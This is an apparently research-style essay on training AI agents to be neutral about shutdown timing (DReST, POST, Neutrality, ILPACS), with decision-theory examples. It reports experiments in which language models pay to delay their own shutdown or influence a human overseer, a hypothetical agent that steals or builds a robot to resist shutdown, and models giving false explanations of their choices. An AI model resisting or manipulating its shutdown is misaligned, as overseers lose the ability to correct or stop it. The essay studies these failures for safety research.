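Mixing can also be the best plan for an agent with complete preferences and no noise. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein gave the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver must take the second of two motorway exits to get home. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads somewhere dangerous, worth 0, and missing both means a night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and the driver cannot remember at either one whether he has already passed an exit.

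If he plans always to leave, he takes the first exit and gets 0. If he plans never to leave, he gets 1. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he expects

4p(1−p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a suitably weighted coin beats both fixed plans, because it gives the driver a chance to do different things at exits he cannot tell apart.

When he reaches an exit, he should think it 60 per cent likely to be the first, because he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that if he uses this belief to choose a new probability of driving on at both exits, he will choose 1/3 instead of 2/3. The puzzle is that his original plan now looks wrong to him, although he has learned nothing that he did not expect to learn.

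Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that a driver at one exit controls only what he does there. If he keeps to the plan at the other exit, leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason at the exit itself to toss the coin, which is useful only as part of the plan.

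DReST puts an agent in much the same position. Over 32 runs at λ = 0.9, choosing between the lengths with even odds earns about twice as much as always choosing the same length. On any single run, though, an agent with even odds earns the same on average from either length. The same agent therefore looks indifferent on a single run and, over the whole meta-episode, follows a mixed strategy that strictly beats every fixed choice.

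The driver example also shows a limit of the sweetening test. If the value of home rises from 4 to 5, the best plan is to drive on with probability 5/8. The driver prefers the improved home to the old one, but he still mixes between exiting and driving on, as he did before. Under Petersen's version of the test, his continued willingness to take either action would count as a preference gap, even though his ranking of home, motel and danger is complete. The test works for a choice that stands alone, but the driver's choice at each exit is part of a plan that covers both exits.

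The driver could recalculate his odds when the payoffs change, but a DReST agent got its odds from training, and once training ends it no longer earns the reward that made them worthwhile. The mixed-strategy reading explains where the odds came from, as account (b) does, but it does not guarantee that the agent would adjust them sensibly, or keep them at all, in a situation unlike its training.

### Hidden differences and deliberate coin tosses

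John Harsanyi's *Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (1973) offers a way to understand mixed strategies without assuming that players deliberately randomize. In his model, each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, and only that player knows how. A footballer might shoot left today because his ankle feels a little stiff, and right tomorrow because it doesn't. He has a definite reason each time, but the goalkeeper can't see it, so the choice looks random to him. As these private variations shrink, the frequencies of the player's choices approach those of the mixed strategy. Game theorists call this purification.

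Purification does not describe the gridworld agents well. An agent receives the same observations in every run of a meta-episode, so differences in its input cannot explain why it chooses differently between runs. It computes the same probabilities each time, and its choices vary because they are sampled at random from those probabilities.

The cause of varied choices is harder to identify in language models. The order of the options can affect the choice, so the October tests checked whether answers varied when the order stayed the same. Reasoning can also affect the choice when it comes before the answer, but in the April experiments it came afterwards, so it cannot have produced the choices. Among the sample answers that Cullen and colleagues print, one DReST answer describes pressing the button as optimal, while another, to the same prompt, includes the statement that "the optimal choice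 is to not press the button". A model that varies its choice may therefore describe each one as the best available, and asking it about its preferences would reveal little.

People, unlike the gridworld agents, sometimes randomise on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked participants to choose between lotteries and repeated some of the questions several times in a row, having told them that the questions would repeat. A large majority still gave different answers at least once, mostly where neither lottery was clearly better, and some paid a small fee to let a coin toss decide. Forgetfulness or a change of taste is unlikely to explain answers that differ within a minute. In later work, *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva ran something close to a sweetening test on people. They varied the value of one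 option and found that many participants chose to randomise over a wide range of values.

Thornley and colleagues cite both studies to support the view that incomplete preferences are common in humans. The experiments are good evidence that varied choices need not be mistakes. They are weaker evidence of preference gaps, because a person with complete preferences might also hedge when unsure which lottery is better. They are also little evidence about why a DReST agent mixes, because the participants randomised without being penalised for repeating an answer, while a DReST agent has had that penalty throughout its training.

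### Preference as a name for behaviour

The designers can reply that much of this doesn't matter, because by their definition an agent that mixes has no preference, whatever produces the mixing. Thornley and colleagues note that behavioural definitions are common in decision theory, and that theirs agrees with how we talk about people. If someone chooses X over Y 60 per cent of the time, we tend to say they have no preference between the two. Cullen and colleagues add that someone who preferred A and chose it with probability 0.7 would be deliberately taking the worse option three times in ten, which seems irrational.

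That last argument has counterexamples. The absent-minded driver can rationally take the exit one time in three, and a person whose tastes change with the weather might choose soup on 70 per cent of days and have a clear preference every day. Cullen and colleagues give most weight to the fact that their definition supports a proof. Combined with a further condition on competent agents, stochastic choice between two options implies that the agent will not sacrifice anything to shift probability between them. This is a good reason to choose a technical term. But the further condition is plausible for an agent with a preference gap and much less so for one that draws a new ranking on every run, so the difficulty now lies in justifying that condition.

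The economist Truman Bewley, and later John Wentworth and David Lorell in a discussion of AI agents, use a rival definition, also based only on behaviour, under which an agent lacks a preference between two options if it sticks with the status quo. Cullen and colleagues object that some choices have no clear status quo. Their June prompts do have one, since the sample prompt offers a choice between keeping the "default shutdown timing" and requesting extra runtime. By the rival definition, an agent with no preference would keep the default every time. The trained Qwen3-8B requests more time in about half of its answers, so it would not count as lacking a preference.

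The rival definition has some appeal for shutdown, because an agent that keeps the default does not switch to a longer run. But it depends heavily on what counts as the default, and a change of wording could make the default the long run instead of the short one. The same agent would then keep the long run.

Another objection to defining preference through stochastic choice is that, if the definition is taken literally, an agent that picks the long run 99 times in 100 has no preference. Its NEUTRALITY would be only 0.08, and we would normally say that it prefers long runs and occasionally slips, as a strong chess player occasionally misses the best move. Cullen and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring NEUTRALITY to be "non-trivial", but they don't give a threshold.

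Cullen and colleagues describe agents with similar NEUTRALITY scores differently. Before any DReST training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the long run with an average probability of 0.789 and had a NEUTRALITY of 0.709. They count it among the models that have preferences between lengths. They count the PPO agents, which scored 0.747 after DReST training, as lacking such preferences. Yet Llama was already mixing between lengths on most prompts, rather than making fixed choices that differed between prompts. Using odds of 79/21 on every prompt would have given it a NEUTRALITY of 0.743, the highest its average allows, and its actual score is close to that.

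A threshold on the odds would make the definition consistent but would still be arbitrary. Measuring how the odds respond when the less popular option improves would be more informative. Suppose an agent chooses long runs 99 per cent of the time, but switches to choosing short runs 99 per cent of the time when they become slightly better. That agent has a complete ranking and a little noise. If its odds instead stay at 99/1 through large improvements that it demonstrably notices, a preference gap becomes a serious possibility, despite the low NEUTRALITY.

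### A menu that would separate the readings

A tester cannot distinguish a preference gap from indifference between shares by making the coins larger, because the best run of each length always has a share of 1. Withdrawing the best long run could distinguish them. In the sample memo prompt, the short run can score 7 or 6 and the long run 10 or 8. A tester could state all four scores and then offer only the short run scoring 7 and the long run scoring 8. Cullen and colleagues always included the best option of each length in the prompts they used to measure NEUTRALITY, so their results do not show what the models would do without the best long run.

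An agent with a preference gap between lengths should keep mixing. One that ranks by shares should take the short run every time, since 7 out of 7 beats 8 out of 10, and one that ranks by raw scores should take the long run every time. The prediction for a mixed strategy depends on training. If the reward had covered such menus and still divided by 10, a learner with confined credit would have learned to take the short run about 57 per cent of the time at λ = 0.9 and 32 runs.

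The table gives the predictions for an agent that trained with division by m and notices the scores and coins. "Random ranking" means an agent that draws a new order of lengths on each run.

| Reading | Long run's coin improves | Two coins, same length | Short 7 of 7 against long 8 of 10 | What fixes the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference gap | Still mixes | Always takes the larger | Mixes | Nothing in the preferences |
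| Indifference between coins | Takes the long run every time | Always takes the larger | Takes the long run | Nothing, and mixes only at an exact tie |
| Indifference between shares | Still mixes | Always takes the larger | Takes the short run | Nothing in the preferences |
| Separate noise on each option's value | Leans further towards long | Sometimes takes the smaller | Leans towards long | The values and the amount of noise |
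| Random ranking | Still mixes, at the same odds | Always takes the larger | Mixes, at the same odds | How often each order comes up |
| Mixed strategy | Still mixes, at the same odds | Always takes the larger | Mixes, leaning towards short | The reward and how the algorithm assigns credit |

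## Whether randomising carries over to risky choices

Thornley raises the worry that an agent that mixes between short and long runs might also mix between allowing shutdown and resisting it, which would make it unsafe. He replies that the two choices differ in kind. In the gridworlds, pressing the button determines how long the run lasts. Outside them, people may still manage to shut down an agent that resists, and may leave running one that doesn't, so resisting and allowing shutdown are each a lottery over run lengths.

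In his example, an agent that resists shutdown has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down at the first timestep and a 99 per cent chance at the second. If the agent allows shutdown, the chances are reversed. He calls the two options same-length lotteries because both give some probability to each of the same trajectory lengths, even though the odds differ.

Thornley argues that competent agents will face only choices of this kind. If an agent gave zero probability to some length after some action, and updated its beliefs in the standard way, no later evidence could raise that probability. An agent that gave a length zero probability would also accept a bet that lost everything if the run had that length and won nothing otherwise.

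If so, the choices used in DReST training, where the length of each option is certain, never come up in deployment. Thornley accepts this and gives preference gaps an indirect role, in which they are supposed to make the agent ignore the odds of each length when it compares same-length lotteries. But an agent that is never certain of its run length would also doubt a training prompt that said the run would last exactly 40,000 timesteps. The argument works only if the agent treats "almost certain" as certain during training and not afterwards.

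### From POST to Neutrality

The first step extends POST from trajectories to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. For two lotteries with no lengths in common, this requires one assumption, Negative Dominance. Under this assumption, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. POST rules out any such preference here because the outcomes all differ in length.

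It is harder to rule out preferences between lotteries that share some trajectory lengths, because an agent that likes money might seem to prefer one of them. Thornley and colleagues compare a certain $3 in a run of one timestep with a gamble that gives a two-thirds chance of $2 in one timestep and a one-third chance of $5 in two. To rule out a preference here, they assume that preferences never run in a circle, and that an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries would also have them in the clearest cases. These are cases where the agent prefers one lottery's outcome in nearly every possible state of the world and disprefers it in none.

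The main premise is If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). Let lottery X give X₁, …, Xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let lottery Y give Y₁, …, Yₙ with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, all strictly between 0 and 1. Under ILPACS, the agent prefers X to Y if it has no preference among X₁, …, Xₙ, prefers at least one Xᵢ to the matching Yᵢ, and weakly prefers every other Xᵢ to its matching Yᵢ. The shift is the move from the p's to the q's, and the cost is getting a Yᵢ in place of an Xᵢ that the agent prefers.

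We can split each lottery by run length, so that X₁ is what X gives if the run has the shortest length, X₂ is what it gives at the next length, and so on. The agent has no preference between these parts because their lengths differ. ILPACS then implies the Neutrality condition: if X is better than Y at some length and no worse at any, the agent always chooses X, whatever the odds of each length.

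Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown.

| Option | Paperclips if the run is short | Paperclips if the run is long | Chance of a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but one that satisfies Neutrality allows it, because resisting yields one fewer paperclip at either trajectory length.

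Together with Neutrality, two more conditions imply that the agent never resists shutdown. First, when the agent has more than two options, it must never choose one if it prefers another. Second, for every way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that is better for the agent at some trajectory length and no worse at any. Thornley thinks the second condition nearly always holds, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use to pursue its goals.

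Thornley also describes exceptions. An agent might take its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect 10 paperclips in the second timestep instead of 2. Resisting then looks better at the longer trajectory length, and Neutrality no longer rules it out. He replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would resist only feebly.

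In another exception, the agent is about to see a coin toss that affects how much it can earn. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the toss goes well. The robot makes a larger share of long runs lucky, which raises the expected value of a long run from 2.5 to 3.33, while a short run is still worth 2. An agent that satisfies Neutrality perfectly would build the robot if doing so took no resources. Thornley expects the resources required to prevent this in most cases.

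### Flipping a coin and paying to bias it

The argument depends most on ILPACS. Thornley defends it with the example of an ice cream shop where a spin of a wheel decides which flavour a customer gets. The customer has no preference among the flavours, so she would surely refuse if the seller offered to bias the wheel for a dollar. She would refuse whether her lack of preference is a gap or exact indifference, so we can't tell which it is from risky choices of this kind.

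Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violates the premise to a person who chooses to decide something by flipping a coin and then pays to bias the coin. Such a person follows a dominated policy, meaning another policy would give them at least as much for less.

In a version of the ice cream case, the customer wastes a dollar. On Monday she can pick mint or pistachio directly, and she tosses a fair coin. On Tuesday she has to spin a wheel that gives each flavour a 50 per cent chance, and she pays a dollar to raise the chance of mint to 90 per cent. Over the two days she expects 1.4 servings of mint. She could have expected the same number without paying by picking mint with a 90 per cent chance on Monday and leaving the wheel as it was on Tuesday. Paying makes sense only if she prefers mint, and in that case she should have picked it on Monday, when it was free.

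The argument also works for uneven odds. A person who chooses to flip a biased coin and then pays to bias it further could have picked the outcome directly. The argument therefore covers an agent that chooses long runs 80 per cent of the time, as long as it was free to choose them every time.

Thornley also expects ordinary training to teach ILPACS. His example is a coffee-fetching agent that picks at random between two identical cups. If it bribed the barista to hand over the right-hand cup more often, it would waste its user's money, and training would correct it. But users often care whether an agent keeps running, because a longer run gets more work done, whereas the user in this example doesn't care which cup arrives. Ordinary training on long tasks could well reward an agent for giving up a little to get more time.

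### If the mixing is only a habit

The customer's coin toss on Monday is evidence about her tastes because she could have had mint at no extra charge. A DReST agent in training, by contrast, loses reward for repeating a length. Over 32 runs at λ = 0.9, always choosing the long trajectory earned about half as much reward as mixing evenly. The agent is more like a customer who is fined whenever she orders the same flavour too often. She might toss a coin on Monday to avoid the fine and still pay for mint on Tuesday, when there is no fine. Her policy isn't dominated, and she may have preferred mint all along.

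Once training ends, the discount for repeated lengths no longer applies. An agent that still valued long runs more highly, as account (c) supposes, would then be missing out on easy gains whenever it chose randomly between short and long runs. If it also gave something up to make long runs more likely, it would be acting inconsistently, and further training for competence might well remove the inconsistency. The agent could either stop making that sacrifice or choose the long run every time. ILPACS requires only that the two behaviours fit together, so it doesn't settle which of them would change, and the agent's behaviour around shutdown depends on that.

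The premise is much more plausible if account (a) is right and the agent mixes because it has no preference to act on. Account (b) yields no prediction as long as training involves only outcomes that are certain. If we extend the reward to risky choices, account (b) yields a definite prediction that is bad for the designers.

Suppose an agent trains with the DReST reward on a repeated choice between allowing and resisting shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives a 10 per cent chance of a long run. Resisting raises that chance to 90 per cent but reduces the available score by a tenth, whether the run is short or long. An agent that always allows shutdown gets short runs nine times in ten. The repeat discount depends on the lengths that actually occur, so these repeated short runs reduce the agent's reward.

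With λ = 0.9 and 32 runs, it earns about 0.72 per run, but would earn about 1.74 on the rare runs when it tried resisting. A learner with confined credit would therefore resist more often, until it was resisting about 45 per cent of the time. It would learn never to resist only if resisting reduced the score by more than 63 per cent.

The DReST reward trains agents to accept worse outcomes for the sake of balance between trajectory lengths, which Neutrality rules out. Designers therefore have to avoid using it on risky choices between resisting and allowing shutdown, and rely on agents to generalise from choices without risk. Thornley and colleagues plan to train agents in gridworlds where outcomes are certain, then measure how they behave when a button delays shutdown only some of the time. This order makes sense because training with the same reward in the second kind of gridworld could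 undo the behaviour they hope to find. They call their argument from mixing to Neutrality "somewhat speculative", and plan to check whether today's language-model agents satisfy ILPACS.

### Paying to delay shutdown

Cullen and colleagues tested whether randomising carries over to risky choices in the language models from their June experiments. They wrote 500 prompts in which a model could leave the odds of shutdown alone or shift them towards a longer run. Shifting the odds always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. The models had trained only on prompts whose outcomes were certain.

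To see how both can be true, suppose that leaving the odds alone gives a 20 per cent chance of a long run, with a memo that scores 7 if the run is short and 10 if it is long. Influencing shutdown raises the chance of a long run to 80 per cent but takes effort, so the memo scores 6 or 9. The expected scores are

leave alone: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6
influence: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.4.

A model that maximises expected score would influence shutdown. A model that satisfies Neutrality would not, because 7 beats 6 and 10 beats 9.

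| Model | Mean probability of influencing, before | After | Share of prompts where influencing was likeliest, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.594 | 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.418 | 0.227 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The after-training figures are averages over five training seeds. The standard deviation of the mean probability across seeds was 0.041 for Qwen and 0.068 for Llama. A general increase in randomness would not explain the change, because it would have moved both models' probabilities towards one half. Qwen's went well past one half, and Llama's started below it and moved further away.

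But neutrality requires the model to refuse every time, and these models are far from doing so. Qwen still has an average probability of about 0.3 of paying to delay its shutdown. If it chose independently on ten such occasions, it would have about a 97 per cent chance of paying at least once. For Llama, the chance is about 92 per cent.

The shortfall is more serious under the researchers' own definition, by which an agent that chooses stochastically between two options lacks a preference between them. Qwen leaves shutdown alone only about 70 per cent of the time, so it has no preference for doing so, although under ILPACS it should have one.

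The share of prompts on which influencing was the most likely option is much lower, at 0.006 for Qwen and zero for Llama. This measure describes how the models would behave if software always took their most probable answer. Qwen would then almost never pay to delay shutdown, but neither model would mix between lengths, which POST requires. If the software samples answers instead, Qwen does mix between lengths, but it pays to delay shutdown in about three cases out of ten.

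Two features of the June experiments also weaken the comparison. The researchers compared DReST models only with models that had no fine-tuning, but any fine-tuning that rewarded higher scores at a given length might make a model avoid lower-scoring options. The figures also predate the group's October finding that option order partly drove some of its language-model results.

### What the models were responding to

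Before training, both models chose longer runs more often than shorter ones, and DReST training brought them to about even odds. This training might only have weakened each model's preference for longer runs. That would make a model less likely to influence shutdown even if it had learned nothing about what it gives up at each length.

The researchers ran three control sets of 200 prompts each to rule out such explanations. In the first, influencing shutdown gave a better score both in expectation and at each length. In the second, it did not lower the score at any length. In the third, it gave a worse score both in expectation and at each length. The table compares the results with what four simple kinds of agent would do, assuming that longer runs offer higher scores.

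| Agent | Main test | Better on both counts | No cost | Worse on both counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies Neutrality | Never influences | Always influences | Mixes | Never influences |
| Maximises expected score | Always influences | Always influences | Always influences | Never influences |
| Mixes out of habit | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time |
| Avoids changing shutdown | Never influences | Never influences | Never influences | Never influences |
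| Qwen after DReST | 0.297 | Favours influencing | Close to even | Weakly avoids it |
| Llama after DReST | 0.227 | Reluctant | Reluctant | Avoids it |

Qwen's choices follow the score at each length. Its willingness to influence shutdown in the first control set shows that it had not simply lost its preference for longer runs. The second set better distinguishes the three accounts. If Qwen's estimates still favoured long runs as strongly as before, it should have taken a free chance to get one. Its choices were instead split almost evenly, which fits account (a) better than account (c).

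The evidence is limited because a model could produce the same pattern by applying the two rules that DReST training rewarded: never accept a lower score at the same length, and mix otherwise. On the risky prompts, such a model would refuse to influence the run's length when doing so lowered its score, accept when doing so raised its score at every length, and mix when its score was unaffected. It would satisfy Neutrality in these tests even if it still valued long runs.

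Influencing shutdown has no advantage in the third set, yet Qwen avoided it only weakly. A remaining preference for higher expected scores cannot explain this. More likely, Qwen's habit of mixing had spread to prompts where one option is plainly worse. The same habit probably explains part of the 0.297 in the main test, which would make that result less worrying as evidence about Qwen's preferences, but the behaviour would be no safer in practice.

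Llama's behaviour does not fit a preference gap. An agent that satisfies Neutrality should influence shutdown when doing so gives a better score at every length, but Llama was reluctant to. It seems to have learned to avoid the option that changes shutdown. This is closest to account (c), in which the model learns a rule on top of whatever it valued before, although here the rule is to avoid an option rather than to randomise.

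Thornley proposed POST as an additional safeguard in case developers fail to train a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. He thinks that aversion is harder to train than POST because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. If Llama's low score in the main test comes from such an aversion, it is little evidence about whether POST leads to Neutrality.

All the prompts in the main test offered to make longer runs more likely. A neutral model also wouldn't give anything up for an earlier shutdown, so prompts that offered one would help to distinguish neutrality from a preference against longer runs. A model that turned down both kinds of offer would be better evidence for the designers' theory than one that turned down only offers of more time.

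An earlier test with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B gave a less encouraging result. Cullen and colleagues described a gridworld in which the model could influence a human overseer to make a longer run more likely. DReST training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent. On ordinary questions about coins, a DReST model of this kind chose the long run 44 per cent of the time.

The two rates are so close that the model may have treated influencing the overseer as another way to choose a long run, and randomised between long and short runs as usual. An agent that draws a new ranking of lengths on every run would behave in much the same way, giving something up for more time whenever it ranked long runs highest. Either way, the model was resisting shutdown at random, which is the failure that Thornley's argument is meant to rule out. The later models did better, but the researchers had changed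 both the models and the prompts, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

### What a longer run is worth

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects to the reasoning that Neutrality requires, even in an agent that follows it perfectly. It compares such an agent to a tax dodger who decides not to pay because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept his money. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. An agent that compares scores only between runs of the same length likewise ignores that it could achieve more by making a longer run more likely.

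Thornley discusses a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether your windscreen ends up intact or smashed, you would rather not have paid, but paying is sensible because it makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley points out that this depends on your preferring to pay and have an intact windscreen over not paying and having a smashed one. An agent with POST has no matching preference for a longer run, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

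That reply works for an agent with a real preference gap. But if account (c) is right, and the agent's estimates still favour long runs, then by its own standards it makes the tax dodger's mistake when it declines to give anything up for a long run. A more capable version might notice the mistake and start resisting.

The objection is also about what the user loses, whatever the agent's own standards are. Thornley gives an example of how large this loss can be. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next timestep. It has a 99 per cent chance of still running if it works, and a 1 per cent chance if it steals. The expected totals are $100 for working and $3 for stealing. But stealing earns a dollar more at each trajectory length, so an agent that satisfies Neutrality steals.

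Thornley concedes that such agents will be reckless, but argues that they will still allow people to shut them down and retrain them, for instance to count theft itself as bad. Developers could then correct harmful choices one at a time, provided the first ones were not disastrous. But this retraining would not make the agent value staying in operation, so it would not answer the objection about longer runs.

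His broader reply is that an agent can be useful while treating its chances of shutdown as fixed. With some further assumptions, he derives a stronger condition called Neutrality+. If two lotteries X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the run has length l, and the sum goes over all the lengths. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. Developers can make some lengths count for more than others by adjusting the utility scales, so the agent can act as if short runs were rare. It cannot let those weights depend on what it does.

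Cullen and colleagues compare this to how a person might behave if certain they couldn't change their risk of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save for later. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 now or invest and earn $3 at the next timestep, if it is still running. Earning now gives $1 in both a short run and a long one, for a sum of 2. Investing gives nothing in a short run and $3 in a long one, for a sum of 3, so the agent invests.

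The agent can also protect itself in other ways. A trash-collecting robot would wait for traffic to clear before crossing a road, because a collision does not count as shutdown, which Thornley defines by the arrival of a particular signal. If that signal comes at the fifth timestep either way, both options have the same length, so the robot compares them by expected utility. It waits because waiting has an expected utility of 3 and crossing at once has an expected utility of 2.

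These examples answer the charge that the agent would be too short-sighted to do good work in the time it has, but not the part of the objection about getting more time. DReST agents press the shutdown-delay button about half the time in the gridworlds, where doing so requires no sacrifice. If delaying shutdown requires any sacrifice and its result is uncertain, an agent that satisfies Neutrality never does it, however much the user would gain. For example, it would not take a minute from its work to ask the user to postpone a scheduled shutdown so that it could finish the job. A user who is watching can postpone the shutdown without being asked, so the loss will be greatest for agents that work unattended.

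## Evidence from inside the networks

According to account (c), training leaves the agent's estimate of long runs in place and adds a rule that overrides it when the agent chooses a length. To check this directly, a researcher would have to trace what the network computes between reading its options and picking one. No published study appears to have done this for an agent trained with DReST. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the models' choices in unfamiliar tests, their written reasons, and studies of how fine-tuning changes other language models.

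The gridworld networks had no earlier preference for long runs to keep, because Cullen and colleagues trained them from scratch. The language models arrived with one, and the researchers altered them through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the original weights W and adds a small trainable correction, called an adapter:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W, r is their rank, and α is a scaling constant. For Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers set both r and α to 16 and adapted all the linear layers. They did not penalize the model for drifting from the original.

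Deleting a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly, so in one sense an old preference always survives LoRA. Account (c) is the stronger claim that, while the adapter is active, the network still ranks the long run higher but no longer acts on that ranking.

### Three possible mechanisms

Training could have equalised the network's value estimates. The network would compute, somewhere between input and output, how good the best run of each length is, and after training the two values would be equal. The agent would mix between lengths because nothing inside it favours either one. This mechanism is closest to what the designers want, although it looks more like indifference between shares than a preference gap.

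Alternatively, the agent could pick a length at random early on and then compare runs of that length in the ordinary way. A language model that answers immediately can't do this, because it computes the same probabilities each time it reads the same prompt, and the only randomness comes when the software samples the answer. A model that reasons first can, because once it happens to write that it would rather finish early, the rest of its reasoning may follow from that sentence. In a gridworld, the agent's position can serve the same purpose as that sentence. A random step towards the button changes what the network observes next, so the agent can plan for a long run without storing any decision.

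A late adjustment would fit account (c) best. The middle layers would still favour the long run, and the last layers would change the answer probabilities so that the output didn't show it.

The June results for Qwen3-8B rule out the simplest late adjustment. A language model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the difference between two scores sets the odds:

odds of long against short = e^(score of long − score of short).

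Before training, Qwen's preference for the long run varied between prompts. If its probability had been 0.995 on every prompt, its NEUTRALITY would have been about 0.045, but it was 0.009. Its preference must have been far stronger than 0.995 on most prompts, and weak or even reversed on a few. Subtracting a constant from the long run's score, such as the 5.3 that corresponds to a probability of 0.995, would therefore have left lopsided odds on many prompts. After training, Qwen was within about three percentage points of even on a typical prompt, a difference in scores of only 0.12.

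A late rule could still produce this result by ignoring the earlier comparison and giving the best option at each length the same score.

### Signs that the old ranking survives

In June, Qwen3-8B split almost evenly between accepting and declining when it could make a longer run more likely without giving anything up, which suggested that it no longer valued long runs much. The October experiments, on larger models that reason before answering, suggest the opposite. The group again offered models a better chance of a long run in return for a lower score at each length. It added a test in which accepting raised the expected score by a median of only 0.4 points. The table gives the share of answers that accepted the offer, first for default models and then for DReST models. The odds are that share divided by the share that declined.

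| Model | Main test | DReST divides the odds by | Low-gain test | DReST divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% → 67.7% | 3.2 | 70.9% → 44.6% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% → 93.4% | 4.3 | 90.7% → 73.4% | 3.5 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% → 66.2% | 3.2 | 75.7% → 48.3% | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% → 75.4% | 5.5 | 92.9% → 71.2% | 5.3 |

DReST lowered the share of answers in which the models accepted a lower score at each length, but on the main test that share was still about two-thirds or more for all four models. An agent that satisfies Neutrality would never accept a lower score at each length. Random error doesn't explain these answers, because the same models accepted a lower score to bring shutdown forward in at most 2.4 per cent of answers.

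The size of the expected gain still mattered. Going from the main test to the low-gain test divides the default Qwen's odds by about 2.7 and the DReST Qwen's by about 2.6. If training had removed the comparison between long and short runs, the size of the gain should have stopped making a difference. DReST seems instead to have left the comparison in place and added a roughly constant offset that counteracts it. The DReST models still influenced shutdown in about 95 per cent or more of answers when doing so improved the score at one length and lowered it at neither, so the effect isn't a general aversion to influencing shutdown.

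This is the best evidence so far for something like account (c), but it still comes from behaviour. The percentages are averages over two sets of prompts that may differ in other ways. The models could also have worked out the expected scores in their written reasoning and treated the higher number as what the user wanted, without otherwise valuing a longer run.

### Explanations written after the answer

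The April models output an option first and the reasons for it afterwards. Cullen and colleagues print four DReST answers. The option is to press the button in two of them and to leave it alone in the other two, and the reasons in all four present it as a sensible way to collect coins.

Some of the reasons given are false. In one answer, the reason for pressing the button is that it is a faster way to reach the larger coin, although the button's only use is to allow a longer run. In another, the reason for not pressing it is that doing so "will not provide any immediate advantage in terms of collecting coins". A third recommends the smaller coin partly because it is smaller. None describes the two lengths as equally good or mentions choosing at random.

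The model gave these reasons after it had chosen, too late to affect the choice. They need not be a coin-maximiser's excuses for a trained habit, because a language model continues text plausibly, and an argument for an option is a plausible continuation of an answer that names it. The reward depended only on the option chosen, not on whether the reasons were true. The 50-token limit also cut some of the reasons off mid-sentence.

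People do something similar. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants didn't notice the swap, and many explained a choice they had never made. Researchers could test Llama the same way by writing the opposite option into its answer and letting it continue. If it defended that option just as readily, its explanations would be no evidence of why it chose.

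Reasoning written before the answer, as in October, can affect the choice but may still leave out the real cause. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option (A). The models became more likely to answer (A), and their reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. The October prompts also told the model to consider what it "actually" wanted and not only the arithmetic, so a sentence about wanting to finish early might be a response to that instruction.

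A better use of the reasoning is to find where the model settles on a length. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method. The paper cuts a model's reasoning off at fixed points, feeds each fragment back in, and reads the probabilities of the possible answers. It applies this method to ordinary multiple-choice questions with several models, including Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, two of the models in the October experiments.

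If the agent picks a length at random early in its reasoning on a DReST prompt, the probabilities of the lengths should be nearly even, then jump towards one length after a particular sentence. If the reasoning keeps concluding that the long run is better but the final line still varies, the agent is more likely to be adjusting its choice late.

### What fine-tuning changes in other models

Much of the plausibility of account (c) comes from earlier studies of fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks and then fine-tuned them until they seemed to have lost an ability. The ability was usually still there, covered by a minimal change that the researchers called a wrapper. A few steps of further training on a task that needed the ability restored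 it. *TuCo* (2025), which measures how much fine-tuning contributes to individual answers, describes such wrappers as usually confined to a small part of the network.

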